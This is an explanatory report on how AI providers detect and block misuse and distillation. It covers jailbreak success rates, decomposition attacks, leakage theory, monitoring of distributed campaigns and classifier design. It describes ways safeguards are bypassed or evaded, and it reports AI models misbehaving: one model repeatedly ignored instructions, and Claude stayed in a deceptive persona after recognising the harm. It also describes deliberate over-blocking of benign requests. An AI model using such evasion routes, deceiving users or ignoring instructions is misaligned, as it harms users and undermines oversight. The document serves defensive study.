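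Later training can weaken the student's refusals. Anyone can do this to an open-weight model, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI also warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well it resists prompts designed to bypass them.

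### Harmless answers and harmful abilities

A student model may acquire more than the abilities on display in the answers it trains on, so blocking only the dangerous answers may not be enough. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues found that, in the one field they tested, outputs that had passed a provider's filters could still raise another model's harmful capability, about two-thirds as effectively as openly harmful training data.

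Research on unlearning, by contrast, suggests that a student model can fail to inherit abilities its teacher has but doesn't show. Unlearning means training a model to lose a particular ability, but the ability often comes back after a little more training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained new networks on the outputs of models that had been through this process. The new networks acquired the abilities displayed in those outputs, but recovered the suppressed ability much less easily than the original models did.

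These results are compatible. A network trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs can learn only from those outputs. Most students in adversarial distillation are already capable models trained on a large part of the internet, and good answers on one subject may help them use what they have already learned about another. Lee and colleagues' finding is therefore reassuring about small models that a company trains from scratch on carefully chosen outputs, but it offers little reassurance about a rival laboratory that trains its own strong model on a teacher's answers.

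### How well do the suspected students refuse?

Several organisations have tested the safeguards of Chinese models that were allegedly trained on American models' answers. The most recent test covered GLM-5.3.

Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, held back the parameters for two weeks, and gave selected security partners early access. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics told them that such protections are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. The screening and monitoring systems are separate from the model, as Anthropic's classifiers are from Claude, so anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without those systems.

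In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and they were partly testing their employer's product. They concede that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders.

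Outside testers have confirmed at least GLM-5.3's cyber capability. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

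The British and American institutes found in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger to small and badly protected organisations more than to well-defended ones such as banks.

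CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, from the same month, are more mixed. Its testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat refusals. But it cooperated fully with all ten exploit-building tasks, which had no stated malicious purpose. Its refusals apparently depended more on stated malice than on how dangerous the work was. On sensitive biology questions, it answered more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

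The oldest of these evaluations found the largest gap. In 2025 NIST, the standards institute that includes CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model had answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. The testers used different requests and attacks across reports, so comparing the 2025 and 2026 figures reveals very little about any trend.

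### Is distillation the cause?

These tests show that several capable Chinese models had weak or patchy safeguards when they were released, but not that distillation was the cause. The testers examined finished models, and a finished model might help with an attack because its training data was copied, because its maker put little effort into refusals, or because its maker sees exploit-building as legitimate security work. Z.ai holds something like the last view. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, and presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted models.

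The comparison with American models also mixes two kinds of safeguard, refusal training and external classifiers. CAISI tested the refusals of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their makers' classifiers switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 without any external system, since that is how a person who downloads it would run it. This is the right way to compare the risks to the public, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from refusal training, which is the only one of the two that could have passed from a teacher to a student.

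GLM-5.2 doesn't quite fit the simple theory that a distilled model gains another model's abilities without its safeguards. Graphistry suspected it was a copy of two American models, yet its refusals were better than those of other Chinese models, and CAISI found it harder to hijack than other open-weight models. Either Z.ai did its own safety work, GLM-5.2 learned some caution from the American models' answers, or Graphistry was wrong.

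An experiment could largely settle whether a model loses its refusals because of the teacher's answers or because of further training in general. Researchers would train one copy of an open model on a teacher's answers and another on an equal amount of ordinary text about the same subjects, and test both for refusals before and after training. If both copies lost their refusals equally, the cause would be further training, not the teacher. Evaluations of commercial models can't substitute for this experiment, because outsiders don't know what those models were trained on.

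Even how much distillation adds to a model's ability is disputed. The two House committees found that "much" of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. They relied partly on classified briefings and consultations with American AI developers, so readers can't check all of the evidence, and some of it comes from the companies making the complaint. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that he doesn't consider distillation the major factor in how Chinese laboratories keep up, although it is the common explanation. Anthropic caught large campaigns totaling more than 16 million exchanges, which shows that the laboratories valued the answers but not how good their models would have been without them.

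### Safety or market position?

If distillation's effect on safety is uncertain and its effect on profits is obvious, providers may restrict it mainly to protect profits. Lambert made the best-informed version of this complaint at the launch of Fable 5, when Anthropic still planned to limit help with frontier model development without telling users. The hidden measure seemed to him "far more about maintaining their competitive position" than about safety. He asked why a company that cared about the danger would not use an ordinary, visible classifier.

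Anthropic then switched to one, and Lambert added a correction saying the change addressed a key concern but did not restore his trust. His sharpest criticism was therefore of a policy on AI research that Anthropic has since abandoned. He accepted that Anthropic had the right to call out distillers.

On distillation itself, he objects that Anthropic has not published enough facts to be fully believable. He suspects that reasoning models tend so strongly to reveal their reasoning that suppressing it completely would make them noticeably less capable. If so, companies would have to weaken their own product to protect it, which may be why they ask governments to act against the copiers instead. He also has little sympathy for providers if the Chinese laboratories were merely paying for answers and using the service as intended, even though the terms forbid it.

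Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports a cruder reaction from commentators, who pointed out that Anthropic had itself been accused of overreaching when it collected data, for example in a case over scraping Reddit. Lichtenberg adds that in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. These are fair points about who may complain of theft, but they have no bearing on whether a distilled model will help somebody attack a hospital.

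Lambert only touches on a stronger argument. The ban on training competing models applies to the homework company as much as to a maker of hacking tools, and it would apply equally to a rival with better safeguards than the teacher's. A rule designed purely for safety would make exceptions based on what the student can do and how its makers will protect it.

In the system card passage that Lambert quotes, Anthropic says it fears speeding up developers whose systems would carry similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it is unsure how severe the danger is. It adds that enforcing the ban avoids helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". This is a reasonable answer to the point about exceptions. A laboratory that works through thousands of false accounts gives the provider no safety plans to review, and a provider that sees only algebra problems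 can't tell whether the copier is careful about safety.

The reply is most convincing for abilities like those of GLM-5.3, where a mistake would permanently give anyone access to serious hacking skill, and much weaker for school algebra. Anthropic also argues that distillation undermines American export controls on chips and lets foreign laboratories close a competitive gap. That argument is about national advantage and would hold even if every student model had perfect safeguards. Anthropic is probably motivated by both safety and competition. Its competitive motive doesn't settle whether restricting distillation is good policy, but it is a reason to want evidence from somebody other than Anthropic.

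## Why can a single prompt not settle the matter?

A provider that receives one algebra problem can't tell whether it comes from a student or from a company collecting a million of them. Most attempts to judge misuse from a single prompt face the same difficulty, because the parts of a harmful project usually have legitimate uses too, and people rarely say what a request is for. The harm also often comes from the whole set of answers rather than from any one of them.

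A school might give its pupils a chatbot that explains history but refuses to write essays. A pupil can still get it to write an essay on the French Revolution by asking for some causes, then an example of each, then a clearer version of one paragraph and a sentence to join two others. Each is an ordinary request for tutoring, and nothing in the wording shows whether the pupil will hand in the result.

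### Parts with honest uses

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of botulinum toxin. Several states pursued it as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraine and muscle spasms. Research on the toxin could serve either purpose.

Ordinary office work can also be dual use. The same document describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to look up suppliers and draft requests for quotes. The goods included magnetometers, solar cells and oxygen systems for aircrews. Anthropic concluded that the customers probably included the Russian defence industry, but it called the requests "individually mundane", since any purchasing department sends letters like these. For some of the orders, it couldn't establish whether the final customer had any military connection, even with access to the rest of the account's activity.

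Blocking every prompt that could contribute to something dangerous would mostly block honest work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic already had reason to suspect this group, so the honest share among all customers must be far higher.

### Purpose outside the text

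The Moscow manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. But someone who read only a request for a magnetometer quote would have seen a claim that the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work.

Anthropic accepts that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields. It concludes that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in those fields, and that the safe course is to offer dual-use abilities through programmes for trusted users. It also regards openly stated malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, because a careful user wouldn't mention it. A model that refuses mainly when users state malicious intent, as GLM-5.2 apparently did in the American government's tests, will therefore stop mostly careless people.

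Sometimes the person writing a prompt doesn't know what the answer will be used for. The Soviet programme Biopreparat, which ultimately aimed at biological weapons, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of them had asked a chatbot a question and honestly explained why, the explanation would still have been wrong.

A prompt's purpose can also depend on what somebody does with the answers. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that the deception was not visible within any single exchange. An honest companion app could send much the same messages to people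 who knew they were talking to a machine. In a few sampled cases, Claude did identify the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

The prompts used for model distillation can come from people who don't know that the answers will train a model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. It showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges to train on. A customer who asked Kimi to repair a spreadsheet, for example, wanted a working spreadsheet, so the request that reached Claude was genuine.

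### Harm in the set

In February Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen in distillation campaigns. The prompt begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and goes on to call for insights grounded in real data and backed by "complete and transparent reasoning".

Many honest customers write prompts like this, so a provider that blocked the prompt would mostly be blocking analysts. Users are commonly advised to give the model a role, and a bank that has to check an analysis before acting on it has a good reason to ask for the reasoning.

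What gave the campaigns away was repetition. Hundreds of accounts that were working together sent Anthropic variations of such a prompt, tens of thousands in all, and every one was aimed at a single narrow skill. The hallmarks of distillation it lists are heavy volume in a few areas, very repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. Only the third can appear in a single prompt, and it doesn't settle the matter because data analysis and coding are also valuable to paying customers.

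*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) shows that testing requests in batches can detect attacks that are hard to spot from a single request. The attack requests came from sources such as encyclopedia text and medical questions, and many looked normal individually. The researchers converted each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far a batch of 1,500 requests differed as a whole from past ordinary traffic. The test flagged every batch in which a quarter of the requests came from an attacker, and 59% of batches in which one in twenty (75 requests) did. It raised a false alarm on only 0.3% of ordinary batches.

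Condensing has a similar structure. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a harmful aim *h* that a user splits into requests q₁ to q_k. Together the requests are enough to achieve *h*, but no single one is:

q₁ ∪ … ∪ q_k ⊨ h, while q_i ⊭ h for every i

The sign ⊨ means "is enough to achieve", and the line through it negates that. The researchers built conversations on this pattern, each with three to thirteen requests and a median of seven. A check that looked for any single request sufficient to achieve the aim could work flawlessly and still pass every request. The researchers also could not trace the harm to a single moment afterwards. They marked the stretch from the model's first harmful step to the completed aim, which had a median length of ten messages.

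### How harmless answers combine

People who run statistical databases have long had to deal with answers that are harmless individually but reveal private information when combined. Suppose a company's pay database gives out averages but never individual salaries. Someone asks for the average pay of the ten people in a department, which is 50,000, and then for the average of nine of them, which is 49,000. The ten earn 500,000 in total and the nine earn 441,000, so the tenth earns 59,000, which neither average reveals on its own. Statisticians call this *differencing*.

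The company could refuse to give averages for fewer than five people, but both questions would pass. A rule that catches the second question has to compare it with the first, so the database needs a record of what it has already answered. Even that fails if two colleagues ask one question each and share the answers.

Another defence is to make the answers less precise. If each average may be wrong by up to 1,000, the total for ten people may be wrong by up to 10,000 and the total for nine by up to 9,000. The tenth salary could then be anywhere from 40,000 to 78,000, although both averages are accurate to about 2%. Differential privacy, a mathematical framework for publishing statistics safely, develops this idea by adding a controlled amount of random error so that no individual's data has much influence on any answer.

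The method is harder to apply to a chatbot, because an explanation with deliberate mistakes in it may be worse than no explanation, whereas an average that is off by 2% is still good enough for most purposes.

### How much an answer leaks

*LLM Censorship* (2023) argued that people can combine permitted outputs into a forbidden one. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov, Han and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, turned the parallel with databases into a theory for language models and added a way to measure the problem.

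Suppose somebody wants the answer to a forbidden question and starts out giving the correct answer a probability of p. After some exchanges with the model, that probability has become p′. The leakage is

p′ × log(p′ / p)

The logarithm measures the factor by which the person's confidence has grown. On its own, it would treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. But the first person now more or less knows the answer, while the second still has almost no idea. Multiplying the logarithm by the final probability gives a leakage of about 1.98 for the first person and 0.02 for the second, using natural logarithms.

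Leakage depends on the asker as well as the answer, because a novice may learn a lot from a sentence that tells an expert nothing new. A provider can't look up what its customers already believe, so the theory uses the worst case over a range of possible askers.

If a safeguard guarantees that any one answer leaks at most ε on average, Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers leak at most

k × ε + a term for how the answers depend on each other

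The first part is accumulation: a hundred answers that each leak 0.01 could leak 1 in total. The second part disappears under certain assumptions of independence, but it can be the larger of the two, as in the salary example. If an outsider thinks the tenth salary is equally likely to be any of ten figures and has little idea what the other nine people earn, either average alone leaks almost nothing, because it fits nearly any salary for the tenth person. Both together raise the probability of the true figure from 0.1 to 1, a leakage of about 2.3. Almost all of that leakage comes from the dependence between the answers, so a tight limit on each answer wouldn't have prevented it.

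A strict limit also makes the model less useful to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues describe a safeguard that returns the model's real answer with probability t and a blank otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any answer could leak. If a provider wants a hundred answers to leak no more than 1 in total, and ignores the dependence term, it sets ε at 0.01. If the most revealing answer could leak 0.5, t is 0.02, and users get a real answer to one request in fifty on average. Because blanks are useless, honest users keep 2% of the model's usefulness wherever the provider applies the safeguard.

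Better designs could waste less, but a second theorem restricts them too. Under any safeguard that keeps to the limit, an honest user can learn a lot only if they want to know something different from what an attacker does, or if the answer would make the attacker surer of harmless conclusions. A baker loses almost nothing under a strict limit on weapons knowledge, but a vaccine researcher may need many of the same facts as the attacker, and the provider can't give the researcher those facts and still guarantee that the attacker won't get them.

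These results concern guarantees against the worst possible asker, so they don't show that practical safeguards are useless. The formula for k answers assumes that the safeguard keeps no record of earlier answers, because the asker can open a new conversation each time. A monitor that does keep a record could allow more in the first few answers and less in later ones, instead of limiting all of them in advance.

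The paper's experiments are more modest than its theory. On multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, answers that passed safety filters still raised a smaller model's confidence in the correct option. The laboratory trials with novices showed that picking the correct option is very different from being able to use that knowledge.

### How evidence about an account adds up

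A provider may also want to know who is asking. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to a distiller, and that a distiller is 1.2 times as likely as an ordinary customer to send a request like the data analyst prompt. The odds that a given account belongs to a distiller start at 1 to 99,999. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, each such request multiplies those odds by 1.2. After one request they are about 1 to 83,000, which is still negligible.

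Suppose the account sends a hundred such requests, and each is independent evidence. The provider multiplies the odds by 1.2 a hundred times, or by about 83 million in total, which brings them to about 828 to 1 that the account belongs to a distiller. The odds first exceed 1 to 1 at the 64th request. That request is no more suspicious than the first, and a reviewer who saw it alone would allow it.

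If the distiller sends the same hundred requests from a hundred accounts, each account stays at 1 in 83,000. The provider has as much evidence as before, but it can't multiply the numbers unless it has reason to think the accounts belong to one party.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) found this effect in simulated campaigns hidden in real chat logs. Each campaign used 50 accounts, and each account sent about 33 requests a week, no more than a typical user. Monitors that judged accounts one at a time detected the campaigns in at most 1% of weeks.

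### When requests are not independent

The figure of 828 to 1 is correct only if each request is independent evidence, and real requests rarely are. Khilar gives the examples of hundreds of students asking about the same problems before a homework deadline, and of a company whose scripts send prompts from one template through several accounts.

Suppose a teacher pastes in a hundred questions from a worksheet. The first question may be 1.2 times as likely to come from a distiller as from another user. But after seeing it, the provider would expect about the same other 99 from anyone who has the worksheet, whether a teacher or a distiller. Those questions therefore add almost no evidence, and the odds that the user is a distiller stay near 1 in 83,000. If the provider instead multiplied the odds by 1.2 for every question, it would wrongly conclude, at 828 to 1, that the teacher was a distiller.

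Most accounts fall somewhere in between. If the hundred requests come in ten batches, and each batch provides as much evidence as one independent request, the provider should multiply the odds by 1.2 only ten times. The result is about 1 in 16,000.

More requests may not help at all if some innocent customers behave exactly as distillers do. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to somebody who runs automated tests on the model, and the tests are indistinguishable from a distiller's requests. The testers outnumber the distillers by a hundred to one. After a million such requests from one account, the provider can be certain that it belongs to either a tester or a distiller, but the odds are still a hundred to one that it belongs to a tester.

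Khilar proves a version of this for groups of accounts. Suppose an innocent group that behaves just like a campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks without a campaign. Then no test based on the requests can detect more than α/π of such campaigns. If the innocent group appears in one week in five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can detect at most 5% of these campaigns.

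Batch tests do worse outside the laboratory, probably in part because ordinary requests can cluster around deadlines or share templates. Liu and colleagues drew their ordinary batches at random from a pool of requests, which breaks up these patterns. When Khilar ran the same kind of test on whole weeks of real chat, it flagged 11.6% of ordinary weeks, against a target of 1% false alarms. Gradual changes in what people ask about may account for some of the difference.

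Where distillers do differ from ordinary customers, even slightly, a provider can make up for weak evidence by waiting. If weekly scores are independent and the campaign continues, the best test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D weeks

where D is the average amount of evidence that a week of the campaign produces. For false alarms of 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6. A campaign with a D of 0.5 takes about nine weeks to detect, and one that imitates ordinary customers well enough to cut D to 0.05 takes about 92. By then the distiller may have finished. Anthropic attributed more than 400,000 exchanges to Xiaomi over just 20 days.

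Relayed requests may reduce D to zero. If Moonshot's customers ask for the same things as Claude's, an ordinary account is as likely to send any given request as Moonshot's account is to forward it. Each request then multiplies the odds by 1, so the odds stay the same however many requests the provider sees. Khilar concludes that such campaigns may be invisible to any monitor that looks only at the requests. A provider would then need other information, such as payment records or network addresses.

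### What one prompt can settle

One prompt is enough to refuse a person who asks outright for a prohibited procedure. The provider doesn't have to work out who is asking or why, because the answer would be dangerous whoever received it. In the notation of Pramod and colleagues, a single q_i already achieves *h*. One prompt is also enough to refuse a person who says they want help cheating pensioners out of their savings, even if the help itself would be ordinary letter-writing.

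Such a prompt can also start an investigation. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application that involved making a virus more transmissible. Staff investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to AI models. The request was reason enough to withhold an answer, but it didn't establish what the scientists intended, and Anthropic says it does not assert that they meant harm.

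Few single prompts point clearly to model distillation. The closest is an attempt to make the model reveal its hidden reasoning, which was the aim of the campaign that OpenAI reported in September. Honest customers seldom need that reasoning, so such an attempt is strong evidence. Suppose it is 10,000 times as likely from a distiller as from anybody else. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a distiller, about ten of every eleven accounts that make the attempt are still innocent, perhaps because a developer used a clumsy template. The provider can withhold the reasoning anyway, since this does the developer little harm, but if it banned every such account on that evidence alone, most of the bans would be mistakes.

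## How do classifiers follow one conversation or one account?

When one prompt isn't enough to judge a request, a provider can run its classifiers on more text. A classifier can score the request, the answer, or both. A monitor can also check the conversation again after every turn, or keep a record of what an account has asked over weeks. The more text a check covers, the more likely it is to detect a task that somebody has split into innocent-looking parts. But wider checks usually take more computing, and they may come too late to stop the first few answers.

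Suppose a bookbinding school offers the public a free chatbot. It may answer any question about bookbinding, but it must not give complete instructions for one binding, which the school teaches in a paid course. Somebody could ask for the instructions outright, or ask six ordinary questions and put the answers together.

### The request

A request classifier scores a request before the model answers it. Most requests are short, so the check is quick and takes little compute, and the provider spends no compute answering a blocked request. The school's classifier would easily catch "Give me the full instructions for the course binding" but would miss "How do I hide the last knot?", because people ask that about all sorts of books.

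A request classifier also has to predict how the model will respond. If the chatbot would have recommended the course, blocking the request only annoys a possible customer.

Even so, a request classifier helps a lot against people who ask for the harmful information in full. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a sample of prompts that people had written, for prize money, to get forbidden information out of one of Anthropic's models. With refusal training alone, about 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding a request classifier cut that to 2%, and adding an answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The 14% figure is already low, probably because many testers had reworded their questions until they no longer asked for quite the same information. Even a model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts.

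### From a written policy to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues built these classifiers from a written policy called a constitution, which lists kinds of content in ordinary language and marks each as allowed or forbidden. Their chemical weapons policy, for example, allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. The bookbinding school might allow advice on thread, paper and repairs, and forbid revealing the sewing order of the course binding. The list of allowed content keeps the classifier from learning to treat every question about sewing a book as suspicious.

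A language model without refusal training then writes requests that fit each rule, along with answers. Each example's label comes from the rule it was written for. The researchers create more examples by translating and rephrasing these, have a model write disguised versions, and add harmless requests from contractors. They then train a language model to predict the labels. Larger classifiers, more training data and more varied rephrasing generally improved detection.

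The trained classifier produces a score, and the provider must choose the threshold above which it will act. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their request and answer classifiers and kept the one that caught the most test attacks within set limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the classifiers to block at most an extra 0.5% of longer conversations from a public collection of chats.

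An early prototype, tuned to let as little as possible through, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The choice of threshold explains only part of the drop in refusals, because the later version also had a longer list of allowed content and covered only chemical weapons.

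In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it sets its classifiers' thresholds to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin" and says it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

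Anthropic's published policy for those cybersecurity classifiers divides uses into four categories: prohibited uses, such as ransomware; high-risk dual uses, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in; low-risk dual uses, such as testing encryption protocols for research; and benign uses, such as installing security updates. The classifiers should block everything in the first two categories. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests as part of the safety margin. Anthropic expects to keep blocking high-risk work, which security professionals do every day, until it can better restrict access to users it knows are legitimate.

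OpenAI also uses models that are given the policy each time they check something. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes two such models, which anyone can download and use with their own policy. The bookbinding school could add a second secret binding by editing a sentence in its policy, whereas with Anthropic's method it would have to generate new examples and train again.

This flexibility reduces accuracy and speed. On OpenAI's internal test, the larger of the two models labelled 46.3% of texts correctly, compared with 52.2% for a similar model that OpenAI uses internally. The test is strict, since a text counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under several policies at once. But OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that reading a policy takes too much time and computing power to do for every text.

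### The answer as it is written

An answer classifier scores what the model writes, so it can catch a forbidden answer to an innocent-looking request without having to predict how the model will respond. But chatbots show their answers word by word, and a check that ran only after the answer was complete would make every customer wait.

Users keep whatever text has already appeared on the screen, so the system has to stop a harmful answer quickly. Sharma and colleagues had their classifier score the answer after every token and stopped it as soon as a score passed the threshold. During their tests, a setup error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so for a while the safeguard seemed to have failed completely.

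Scoring unfinished text creates a problem in training. Suppose two of the chatbot's answers open with the same paragraph about choosing thread, but only one goes on to reveal the course binding. The labels apply to whole answers, so the same harmless paragraph appears once as "forbidden" and once as "allowed". Ordinary training would push the classifier's score for that paragraph, and for every answer about thread, towards 0.5, halfway between the two labels.

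*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 system, introduced a way to reduce this problem for linear probes, a type of classifier. A linear probe takes as input the protected model's activations, rather than the text. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a raw score, z. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) turns z into a probability, so a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95, and −3 becomes about 0.05.

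During training, the error at each token counts in proportion to e^z, so a token with a raw score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. A low score on the paragraph about thread therefore adds almost nothing to the training penalty, even when the answer later reveals the binding, while a high score anywhere in an answer that stays harmless adds a lot. The researchers also averaged raw scores over 16 tokens, because a long answer has hundreds of tokens and a single odd one could otherwise set off a false alarm.

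A probe also adds very little computation, since the protected model computes the activations anyway. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

### Request and answer together

An answer can be meaningless without its request. If somebody asks the school's chatbot which hole the thread goes through next in the course binding, the answer might be "The third one, from the back". A classifier that reads only answers has no basis for flagging this one. A classifier that reads only requests can detect that the question is about the course binding, but not whether the chatbot gave away a step or declined.

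An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request. It first scores the request alone, then keeps scoring as the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues built one because testers had found ways past an older pair of classifiers that scored requests and answers separately. Their version used about 50% more computing than the older pair, mainly because it checked answers with a larger model.

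To compare the two systems, they again paid people to attack each one. They counted an approach as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would have given. Testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older pair, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is about half the rate, but at the old rate they would have found only about four in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. The reasoning about the third hole supports exchange classifiers at least as much as these numbers do.

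### A cheap check before an expensive one

Nearly all requests are harmless, so running a large classifier on every exchange wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small classifier can be oversensitive, because the customer notices nothing unless the larger one also flags the exchange.

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one. If the large one uses 3 units per exchange, checking a thousand exchanges with it takes 3,000 units. Running the small one on all thousand takes 1,000, and passing 10% of them to the large one, as the researchers did, adds 300. The small classifier therefore accounts for 77% of the 1,300 total. Saving more requires a first check that uses less compute, and a probe uses almost none.

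In the final design, a probe scores every exchange and passes those above a threshold, which came to about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. If the probe's raw score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, a probability of about 0.44.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Customer requests refused |
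|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the fall in computation. Assuming the older pair added about a quarter to the computation needed to run the model, as in 2025, the final design adds less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Testers found fewer weaknesses in all three newer designs, though the counts are small. Specialists outside the prize scheme still got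 round the design that uses two exchange classifiers, after substantial effort.

A two-stage system can miss anything its first check lets through, however good the second is, so it matters what the first one checks for. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of misuse, whereas OpenAI's first check, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), tests only whether the content is related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. If it is, a slower "safety reasoner", a model trained to apply OpenAI's policy, classifies the answer and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category.

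A topic is easier to recognise than misuse, so OpenAI's first check is probably less likely to miss a biology question because of its phrasing. But it has to send many harmless biology questions to the reasoning model, which is expensive to run. It would also miss parts of a dangerous project that don't involve biology or computers, such as a letter to a supplier.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that work on the model's activations, much as a probe does. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check determines whether to block it. Most people never notice a delay because the system pauses only suspicious answers.

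OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well the two-stage system did on deliberately difficult examples.

| Subject | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the answer | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

In cybersecurity, the prompt check missed about 25% of the cases and the answer check about 20%. If the misses had been unrelated, only about 5% of cases would have got past both checks. In fact 19% did, so the checks evidently missed many of the same cases, and the prompt check added less than one percentage point to what the answer check caught alone. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues' probe worked well with a separate classifier because the two made less similar mistakes than a pair of separate classifiers did.

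### The conversation

Checking exchanges one at a time still misses the six ordinary questions. A conversation monitor scores the whole conversation so far after each turn. In 2025, Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed lightweight monitors for this purpose.

Suppose the school's monitor estimates the probability that the conversation as a whole is giving away the course binding. The scores below are invented.

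| Turn | Question | Score of the request alone | Score of the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which thread is strongest for sewing a notebook? | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | How wide should the spine be for 120 pages? | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 3 | Where do I punch the holes along the fold? | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | How does the thread get from the cover to a separate spine? | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 5 | How tight should it be before I add the next pages? | 0.05 | 0.62 |
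| 6 | How do I hide the last knot? | 0.04 | 0.80 |

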